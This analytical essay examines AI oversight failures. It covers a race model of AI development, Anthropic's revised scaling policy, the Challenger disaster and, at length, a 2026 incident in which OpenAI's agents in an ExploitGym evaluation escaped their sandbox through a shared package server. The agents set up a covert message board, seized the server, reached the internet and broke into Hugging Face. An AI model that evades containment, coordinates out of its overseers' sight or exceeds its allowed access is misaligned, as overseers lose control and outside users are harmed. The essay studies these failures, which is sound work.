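| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, as it is in the model generally. The order of the other two cases can change. In the bottom row, where enmity is moderate and ability matters little, full information is safer than private information.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, so today's race is probably closer to full information.

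In the model, the harmful information is about which team is ahead. People can become more intelligent without learning that, so the model doesn't imply that smarter people are more dangerous. Raising every team's capability by the same amount would change nothing, since only differences between teams decide the race. Giving one team a large lead would make the race safer for as long as the lead lasted.

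The model does show that understanding the risk is not enough, since its teams know the exact probability of disaster and still accept it. But it assumes that each unit of precaution always reduces speed by one unit, which leaves out the possibility that able researchers might find precautions that slow teams down less. It also leaves out regulators and enforceable agreements.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

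In February 2026, Anthropic gave competition as a reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

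The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but nobody can bring that about alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

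Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy described other difficulties. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

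Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. The first promise resembles what the leading team does in the race model, where a larger lead allows more safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains the appendix on competitors.

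GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, partly defends the change, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. But it warns that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Someone who blames incentives could argue more harshly that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise when it expected pausing to become expensive.

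### When a reasoned response to rivals is a failure

Whether this counts as an oversight failure depends on what the overseer is responsible for. Anthropic's leaders oversee Anthropic's models and can delay them. If they released a model they believed to be dangerous because a rival was about to release a more dangerous one, that would be an incentive limit. But they have little control over the total risk from all companies, so they face a power limit in overseeing that risk.

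An incentive limit of this kind is not always someone's fault. If releasing the model carries a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, and pausing would only let a rival go first with a 6 per cent chance, someone who cared only about public safety would also release it. Oversight of the industry would still have failed, because the industry would have taken a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe.

That reasoning assumes that the company is safer than its rivals and that its pause would not change how they behave. In the race model, where all teams are alike, one team dropping out lowers the chance of disaster because the rest face less competition. With e = 1, μ = 2 and no information, going from five teams to four lowers it from 60 to 50 per cent. Anthropic can reply, perhaps rightly, that real companies are not alike and that it is among the more careful ones. But every company in a race has reason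 to believe that about itself, and Coxon describes this belief as what keeps Anthropic racing.

Outsiders can partly check whether a company carries on only because of its rivals. If so, it should welcome rules that would stop every company, and it should slow down when it is ahead. Anthropic passes this test in its stated policies, since it recommends that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers and promises to use a lead for safety. But Anthropic itself will judge whether it has a lead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. The promise will be good evidence of Anthropic's motives only if the company gives up a profitable release to keep it.

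### Institutions as the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes a related argument about AI researchers instead of human ones. It concerns the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. The "big" version of the plan, as the paper calls it, assumes that a lack of capability holds alignment research back, so more capable AI would speed up the research as fast as it increased the danger. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

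The paper rejects that assumption. It argues that useful progress on automated alignment depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are the main bottleneck.

Institutional capacity matters just as much for human overseers. A warning improves safety only if the organisation can check it and is willing to delay a release because of it. If executives ignore their own staff when a deadline is near, they may ignore a more brilliant employee too. A company would also struggle to set up independent reviewers and a working right of veto in the last few months before a dangerous release, however much intelligence it had available by then.

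The paper's objection to the timetable is less relevant to enhancement. Nobody expects human intelligence to rise automatically as AI becomes more dangerous, and the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also leave time to build institutions. A company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, so it could soon run short of capacity to check their results. A few hundred enhanced people would strain that capacity much less.

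An institution also cannot solve every problem that holds up alignment research. Even with no structural barriers, a well-run company with patient investors would still be limited by its competence to judge the results of the fuzzy tasks described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, whether people or AI systems had done them.

### Incentives depend on what people believe

A chief executive may have chosen the release date, the investors and the bonus scheme because he underestimated the danger. An apparent incentive limit in a middle manager may therefore have begun as a competence limit in the chief executive. Coxon's remark about OpenAI supports this objection, and so does Marcus's *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026). Although Marcus also blames greed, he writes that OpenAI's people "simply don't have good judgment" and that good cybersecurity practice could probably have prevented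 the Hugging Face attack.

A small change to the race model shows how much a mistaken belief could matter. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows the odds. In the two-team race with e = 1, μ = 2 and no information about capabilities, cutting safety by ε from its maximum brings a gain of ε/2 and a loss of ε/2, so both teams stay completely safe. If both thought the danger was half as great as it is, the loss would seem to be only ε/4, and they would keep cutting until no precautions were left. Their mistake would make disaster certain instead of impossible. The example exaggerates the effect because the teams start exactly at the point where any further pressure makes them cut safety, but it shows that competition can make good judgement more valuable.

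Defenders of the incentive view can answer that correcting the estimate does not end the race, since the 42 and 60 per cent chances of disaster above are for teams that already know the odds. Enmity is harder to classify, because it mixes values with beliefs. A company may treat a rival's success as a disaster because it wants the money itself, or because it has concluded that the rival is reckless. More intelligent leaders might correct that belief if it is wrong, but they would have no obvious reason to want the money less.

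Incentives can also cause the misjudgement itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that "confirmation bias and conflicted incentives" can weaken the argument when a developer assesses its own system. Six outside reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The case assumed that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth.

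Six part-time reviewers found that gap using a method from other safety-critical industries, so finding it did not take exceptional intelligence. Their review does not show why DeepMind missed it. DeepMind may have had a conflict of interest, or it may have been unfamiliar with how engineers in those industries build a safety argument.

### Whether abler people could agree to slow down

The race model has bad outcomes because each team chooses alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways out, including building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium. Someone who favours enhancement can say that these are hard design problems, which present leaders have not solved but a sufficiently able group would.

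The present leaders seem to know roughly what they need. In September 2026, according to The Irish Times, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. But a joint slowdown might break antitrust law and would not bind Chinese companies.

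Greater ability would probably help most with verification. To trust an agreement, each company has to know that the others are keeping their precautions in place. It doesn't need to know how capable their models are, which is the information that increases the danger in the race model. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capability can interfere with building trust. An inspection scheme that revealed a rival's precautions but not its progress would be valuable, and more able people would presumably have a better chance of inventing one.

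Even more capable overseers would need a government to grant an antitrust exemption or to bind a company that refuses to sign an agreement. If rival companies' lawyers and engineers were equally capable, they would also be better at finding loopholes. OpenAI's founders were intelligent people who put a nonprofit board in control, yet when that board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was back within days. More capable founders might have foreseen that a board needs more than the formal right to dismiss a chief executive, but they would then have had to persuade investors to fund a company whose board could actually do it.

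## The view that organisations fail to pass on what their members know

An organisation can fail even when its people are capable and well-meaning. Information may not reach those who need it, as at OpenAI, where some staff knew things that the leaders of an incident response did not. Or people may see a warning sign so often without anything bad happening that they stop treating it as a warning. More intelligent staff might not prevent either kind of failure if each person still sees only part of the evidence.

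Sociologists developed this account from accidents in mines, power stations and spacecraft. Their best-known case is the American space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent about ten years on the case, called it "the most well-recorded disaster ever", according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Even so, people have drawn at least four different diagnoses from that record.

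### How trouble builds up

For his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied official reports on 84 accidents and disasters. He found that trouble had usually built up over an "incubation period", often lasting years. During that time, people overlooked or misread events that did not fit the organisation's beliefs about where danger lay. Different departments held different pieces of the evidence, and nobody put them together. People dismissed complaints from outsiders, or dealt with a more obvious danger and thought they had dealt with the whole problem. At Aberfan in Wales, local people had complained about the colliery waste tips for years before one slid onto a school in 1966, killing 144 people.

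Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, made a more pessimistic argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought the most dangerous systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a surprise there can usually wait, whereas one in a nuclear plant often can't. Perrow argued that in complex, tightly coupled systems small faults will occasionally combine into an accident however careful the staff are, and that extra safety devices can make this worse by adding more parts that interact.

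Perrow did not count Challenger as an accident of this kind, because a single component failed and engineers had warned about it. The case is a better test of Turner's and Vaughan's ideas.

### The night before the launch

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments that the contractor Morton Thiokol built in Utah. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the O-rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, found that the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster had failed.

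The Commission reconstructed the previous evening from testimony. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). In a teleconference at 8.45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA staff at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold would harden the rubber O-rings and make them slower to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was the 53°F flight of January 1985, when hot gas had got past the primary O-ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it.

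Thiokol's bench tests from 1985 also suggested that cold was dangerous. The Commission reports that at 100°F the rubber kept contact with a metal surface that was moving away from it. At 75°F the rubber lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

Someone on the call objected that soot had also been found behind an O-ring after a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but when NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him.

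George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, rejected the engineers' reasoning. He later testified that Thiokol had proposed a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under that rule the shuttle might not fly until April.

Kilminster asked for five minutes for Thiokol's staff to confer privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice-president then reversed the recommendation. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer had spoken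 in favour of launching. When Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m., Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

### The Rogers Commission's diagnosis

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process, and much of its evidence is about information that did not reach the people deciding whether to launch. About fifteen minutes after the teleconference ended, Mulloy spoke by phone to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. He said that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich testified that he knew nothing of Thiokol's objections, as did his superior at NASA headquarters, the launch director and the head of the launch site. The Commission thought that a launch would have been "highly unlikely" if those who decided had known all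 the facts.

Earlier warnings had also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. At a Marshall review after the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy presented an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. By the headquarters review, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

A message could also be received but misunderstood. On the morning of the launch, managers at Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might damage the orbiter. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA knew the company considered the launch unsafe. His representatives told NASA that they could not assure that it was safe, but NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation against launching. The ice did not cause the accident, but this was a purer information-flow failure than the O-ring dispute, since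 both sides were in the same meeting and each thought it had understood the other.

But the Commission also found faults other than poor communication. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer", which describes an incentive limit. It also concluded that neither NASA nor Thiokol had properly analysed the temperatures of earlier flights, which suggests a competence limit.

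### The popular diagnosis

Most people know a simpler version, in which managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to keep to schedule. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, calls this a story of "amoral calculation". The Commission's report gave this version some support, criticising NASA for cutting back safety programmes while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights was building (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Boisjoly also told the Commission that he felt Thiokol's managers were under a lot of pressure to launch.

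Hardy later argued that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours (quoted in Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002). This is reasonable, because losing a shuttle would damage the schedule far more than a delay would. But Mulloy thought the 53°F limit might ground the shuttle for months, which gave him a stronger motive to resist it but also a legitimate reason to ask for good evidence.

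### Vaughan's diagnosis

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the managers had followed the rules and had not knowingly taken an unacceptable risk. Over several years, however, they and the engineers had changed which risks they considered acceptable. She called this the normalization of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains as a process in which people gradually redefine something abnormal as normal.

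The flight history in the Commission's report shows how this could happen. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

| Flight | Damage found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | Marshall did not report it at the next headquarters review |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary O-rings in two joints | NASA accepted possible erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a test ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
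| January 1985 | Gas passed primary O-rings, and heat reached a secondary one | Headquarters accepted the risk, partly because a second O-ring was there as a backup |
| April 1985 | A primary O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the backup lost 0.032 | Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for each of the next six flights |

Each time, engineers had a technical argument for accepting the damage. The 0.090-inch limit, for example, came from a calculation that assumed the primary O-ring would seal. When one failed to, staff concluded that an earlier leak test had been too weak to reveal the fault, and raised the test pressure. NASA and Thiokol knew that a stronger test could blow holes in the protective putty, letting more gas reach the O-rings. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 per cent after one increase in pressure,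 and to 88 per cent after another. Staff therefore had an explanation for much of the damage, which probably made it less alarming.

Each safe return also seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Even if every launch had a 5 per cent chance of disaster, NASA would have had about a 29 per cent chance of achieving the 24 successes in a row that it had before Challenger.

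Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's division of work can hide information without anyone intending it. Aldrich gave several examples in his testimony. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly-tracking system never forwarded it to him. Marshall also arranged the budget for new test casings directly with headquarters, so Aldrich did not see the purchase, which might have alerted him. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book published on the American health agency's patient-safety site, lists these separate pockets of knowledge and a culture of explaining away unwelcome results as her two main causes besides schedule pressure.

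Vaughan accepted that the schedule mattered. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes her as writing that compromises between cost, schedule and safety were "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike". She thought that people had absorbed the pressure into their ordinary judgement long before the Challenger launch in January 1986, so nobody had to weigh the launch date against the lives of the seven crew members the night before.

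Her claim that people followed the rules is only partly right. Mulloy testified that the O-ring dispute was a matter for his level, broke no launch rule and needed no waiver. But NASA's procedures required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about launch constraints, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so.

### Tufte's diagnosis and the engineers' reply

Edward Tufte, an expert on data visualisation, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that the engineers had the right theory but never showed clearly that damage increased as the temperature fell. Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* summarises his complaint that they arranged the O-ring data by launch date instead of temperature. Tufte drew a graph of damage against temperature for all the earlier flights and claimed that nobody who saw such a graph would have dared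 to launch.

Earlier flights showed a link between low temperature and O-ring damage. On the eve of the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F with no obvious trend. The Commission also included the undamaged flights in its comparison. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coolest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

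The stronger leak test does not explain this. All four cool flights came after Thiokol raised the test pressure for the joints between segments, but so did eleven warm flights, and only two of those eleven had damage in these joints.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied that Tufte had misunderstood what the engineers knew. They say that judging fault depends on three conditions, which are competence, acting voluntarily, and knowledge. An investigator who assumes that two of them hold will find the fault in the third. Robison and colleagues say Tufte assumed that the engineers knew the temperatures of every launch, and so concluded that they were incompetent. The engineers had tried to get those temperatures but did not have them.

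They also object that Tufte plotted overall O-ring damage, including erosion, when the engineers were mainly worried about blow-by, which is hot gas passing an O-ring before it seals. He also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ greatly. On the day of the 53°F flight, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so his version needs independent support. But if the engineers had asked for the temperatures and not received them, their lack of a graph was at least partly due to a failure to pass on information. They also reached the right recommendation without it. Tufte's best point is about persuasion, because with his graph the engineers could have answered the objection that a 75°F flight had soot as well.

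### Evidence that would separate the diagnoses

The popular diagnosis and Vaughan's differ over what the managers believed that night. Mulloy faced an incentive limit if he thought the launch was too dangerous, and misjudged the risk if he thought it was safe. His earlier actions show concern about the O-rings but don't settle which he believed. In January 1985 he urgently asked for a full history of the damage, and that July he imposed the launch constraint.

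Mulloy's silence about the O-rings when he spoke to Aldrich is also ambiguous. He testified that his level settled many problems without telling Aldrich. An investigator could check whether he usually reported settled disputes with contractors before other launches. If he did, his silence this time would suggest concealment, but if he rarely did, it would look like routine.

Comparing flights under different amounts of schedule pressure would also help test Vaughan's account, which implies that managers would accept O-ring damage even when they had plenty of time. One earlier decision suggests that schedule pressure did matter. In March 1983, NASA waived a rule requiring a backup for critical parts, after Marshall had decided that the second O-ring could not always serve as one. Headquarters approved the waiver less than a week before the next launch. Two shuttle managers said that its purpose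 was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection.

To test the information-flow diagnosis, an investigator needs to know what the uninformed officials would have done with the information. The launch director said he would not have launched, but he said so after the disaster, and hindsight may have biased his answer. Officials' responses to the warnings they did receive are better evidence. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a history of the O-ring damage that the Commission considered detailed enough to require action before the next flight. The flights continued, though the briefing itself had concluded that it was safe to fly. On the morning of the launch, Marshall's director, William Lucas, also learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F. He told nobody, because he had seen the signed recommendation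 to launch. Better communication might have prevented the accident, but these examples make that less certain than the Commission suggested.

Tufte's claim could be tested by showing the graph to engineers and managers who do not know what happened. The result would probably depend on the question they had to answer. Boisjoly and Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night had to prove that it was unsafe. No earlier flight had been colder than 53°F, so even a perfect graph could not have proved that the seals would fail near freezing, though it could easily have shown that nobody had good evidence that they would work.

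### Whether this account excuses too much

Several people at NASA and Thiokol made identifiable choices. Reinartz's deputy twice advised him to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed to a member of the Commission that he had personally decided not to. Mason pressed Lund to think like a manager, and Mulloy repeatedly signed waivers. One objection to explaining the disaster by culture and structure is that it may seem to leave nobody in particular responsible. Perrow raised a version of this objection in the 1999 edition of his book, where he argued that Vaughan had put culture in the place of power.

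Vaughan's account can explain why these choices seemed reasonable without implying that they were blameless. People also drew the reporting lines, set the launch rate and decided what counted as an anomaly, so a structural explanation can add those at the top to the list of people responsible. An investigator who stops at "the culture" risks never asking what each person knew and could have done.

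Looking beyond the individuals also has a practical purpose, because replacing the managers of 1986 was not enough to prevent a failure similar to Challenger. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. According to Vaughan's analysis, as summarised in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, staff had come to treat foam strikes as normal, and poor communication between layers of management had made the problem worse. But NASA still had launch schedules and limited budgets in 2003, so the second failure is better evidence against blaming a few bad managers than against blaming incentives.

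## Whether the overseers correctly identified the problem

NASA's staff noticed the O-ring damage years before Challenger and measured it to a thousandth of an inch, but they misjudged how serious it was. An overseer of AI can likewise see a signal without understanding it, or understand what is happening and still think it harmless. So the first two of the six questions, whether anyone noticed and whether they understood, cover three steps: noticing a signal, working out what it means, and judging how serious it is.

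Whether the overseers noticed the problem usually leaves the clearest evidence. Monitoring software timestamps each alert, and a ticketing system records who opened it and when. If there was no alert, an investigator can check whether the company kept logs and whether reading them was anyone's job. The cause a responder entered in the ticket, the colleagues she consulted and what she chose to repair are evidence of how she understood the problem. The best evidence of how serious she thought it was is a severity rating or a decision, with her reasons, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Later recollections are much weaker evidence because hindsight bias affects the people who were there as well as those judging them.

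### From the first messages to the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. But the agents could all reach a shared server, hosted by OpenAI, that supplied software packages. Agents in earlier training runs had already used this server to leave messages for one another and, later, to get onto the internet.

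OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, describes both what the agents did and what the staff saw.

| Date in 2026 | The agents | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving messages on the package server, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
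| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | Lost the message board when staff rebuilt the server | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, made a new message board and found Hugging Face users' login credentials | Did not know |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
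| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer after it disclosed an attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led responders to stop ExploitGym and, a day later, to connect it with Hugging Face |

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. Someone at OpenAI had seen agents misusing the server about six weeks before the break-in, which took less than three days.

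### What the team saw in late May

OpenAI does not say which team made the late-May observation, how the team interpreted it, or whom it told. Press accounts describe the observation differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* follows OpenAI's wording more closely, saying that an internal team had observed it.

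A large company doesn't necessarily know what one of its teams has seen. If the team understood the messages but word of them never reached anyone who could act, this was an information-flow failure. If the team mistook them for a harmless oddity, it was a competence limit.

There is some evidence for each. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post accompanying the technical report, says that weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. That suggests a warning was sent but not acted on. But OpenAI also describes cheating by its models as a constant problem, and says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has observed. A team used to seeing agents cheat could easily have treated this case as more of the same, much as NASA's engineers came to accept each new instance of erosion.

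OpenAI seems to have missed other signals from the same period. Agents wrote their first known file to the server on 20 April, five weeks before the team's observation. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to probe the site, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He and others who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that the probing led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the activity went beyond the disclosure.

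Wiedermann-Moeller called this a missed opportunity to prevent the July attack. He may be right, but he was searching after the attack had become famous, and nobody in May had that reason to look for OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. According to OpenAI, responders linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as an improvised message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

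The responders noticed the signal and found the right source. How much they understood is harder to say, because the phrase "improvised message board" comes from a report that OpenAI published two months later, and investigators may have supplied it once they knew the whole story. If the responders used the phrase that day, they understood a good deal, but if they wrote only that a cyber test was scanning the network, they had found where the activity came from but not what it was.

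The responders may have misjudged the danger. ExploitGym is designed to make agents attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour during an ExploitGym run can look like a sign that the test is working. A responder who traced the alert to the test might think she had explained it, but she would still need to find out whether the agents were staying inside the test. No outside victim had complained. The responders may also have missed evidence of something worse. On the evening of 26 June (UTC), the agents had taken administrator control of the server and created two accounts for themselves. Responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone had looked for one on 27 June.

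The overseers may instead have understood the problem well enough but been reluctant to interrupt the work. Stopping an evaluation wastes computing time and delays whoever is waiting for the results. Managers had told staff to run tests as fast as possible so that models came out on time, according to *OpenAI çalışanları güvenlik risklerine karşı uyarmış*, a summary of New York Times reporting in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. The words "not required" fit this reading slightly better, since a responder can think stopping would be wise and still say it isn't required.

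Someone working through a checklist could also have used the same words. Since the incident, OpenAI has been drawing up a list of triggers for escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. If staff had no such list in June, they may have applied rules meant for human intruders, found no intruder, and answered accordingly. That would still be a limit of competence, but a better rule or a short briefing could have fixed it.

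The ticket from that day could settle much of this if it includes a severity rating and a reason. "Expected behaviour for this evaluation" would suggest that the responders misjudged the problem, while a note that the agents had gone beyond their limits but the run was nearly finished would suggest that they recognised the problem but were reluctant to act. Messages between the responders and the researchers running the test would show whether anyone asked for it to continue.

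It would also help to know what the responders checked. If they were worried, they would probably have tried to find out whether the agents had reached the internet. A failure to check could mean that they thought the test was behaving normally, or that they preferred not to find out because they did not want to stop the run.

If the ticket gives no reason, an investigator could collect all the alerts that on-call staff traced to an evaluation in 2026 and check whether staff stopped short, cheap runs more readily than expensive ones close to a deadline. If so, expense and deadlines were affecting their decisions. If they let nearly everything continue regardless, misjudgment or a weak rule is more likely. She could also show the ticket, without the outcome, to on-call engineers at another company. If most of them would have let the run continue, there is little reason to single out the people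 on duty that day.

OpenAI's technical report reproduces none of these records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. METR's outside investigation examined the agents' behaviour, not the staff's.

On the published facts, misjudgment seems somewhat more likely than reluctance. Reluctance would mean that the on-call staff recognised the danger on 27 June and kept quiet, yet the people handling the incident on 5 July apparently missed it with much more evidence. But this is a weak inference, because pressure to keep the tests running could have affected both groups.

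### The repair of 5 July and the restart

The server failed late on 4 July under the load of the agents' activity. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, software that had been added and could run commands, and other signs of a complete takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. On 6 July, with a rebuilt server running, OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker of the affected software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

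The responders' repairs show that they thought the problem was a compromised server. They closed the hole, kept a copy of the server's storage for investigation and told the manufacturer, which seems a competent response to that problem. But closing one hole does not stop agents that look for a way out whenever they cannot complete a task.

OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The restarted test gave agents many of the same unsolved tasks. Some agents were also running on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were accessible. The rebuild had wiped the board, which OpenAI calls a side effect, but an agent had started another by the afternoon of 8 July.

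Recognising that problem took knowledge of AI behaviour. A security engineer knows how intruders behave and asks how this one got in, whereas someone who studies AI behaviour might have asked why agents with separate tasks were cooperating and whether they would do it again on a clean server. OpenAI now says that such cases can need people from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training is the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). The response on 5 July therefore looks like a limit of competence, due more to a lack of knowledge than a lack of intelligence.

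That diagnosis holds only if the responders believed the repair was enough. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or on what grounds. If whoever approved it doubted the repair but wanted the results anyway, the restart was a failure of incentives.

### What was not apparent to the leaders

OpenAI says that during the response in early July, neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. These two claims lead to different diagnoses.

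If the leaders did not know that the message board existed, the failure was in the flow of information. The late-May team had seen an agent using the board and, according to OpenAI, the responders of 27 June had traced an alert to it. Smarter leaders would still not have known about an observation that nobody had passed on to them, although they might have asked whether anyone had seen agents misuse the server before. If the leaders knew about the board but didn't see why it mattered, they lacked understanding rather than information.

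The blog post doesn't settle which of these it was. OpenAI applies the statement there to the leaders responsible for the 5 July response, which leaves open what other leaders knew. The post also says that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood", without saying by whom. If nobody in the company understood them, better communication alone might have changed little. A report that an agent had left a note on the package server would not have alarmed many people unless the sender also explained that agents on separate tasks could now share what they learned, including how to get out.

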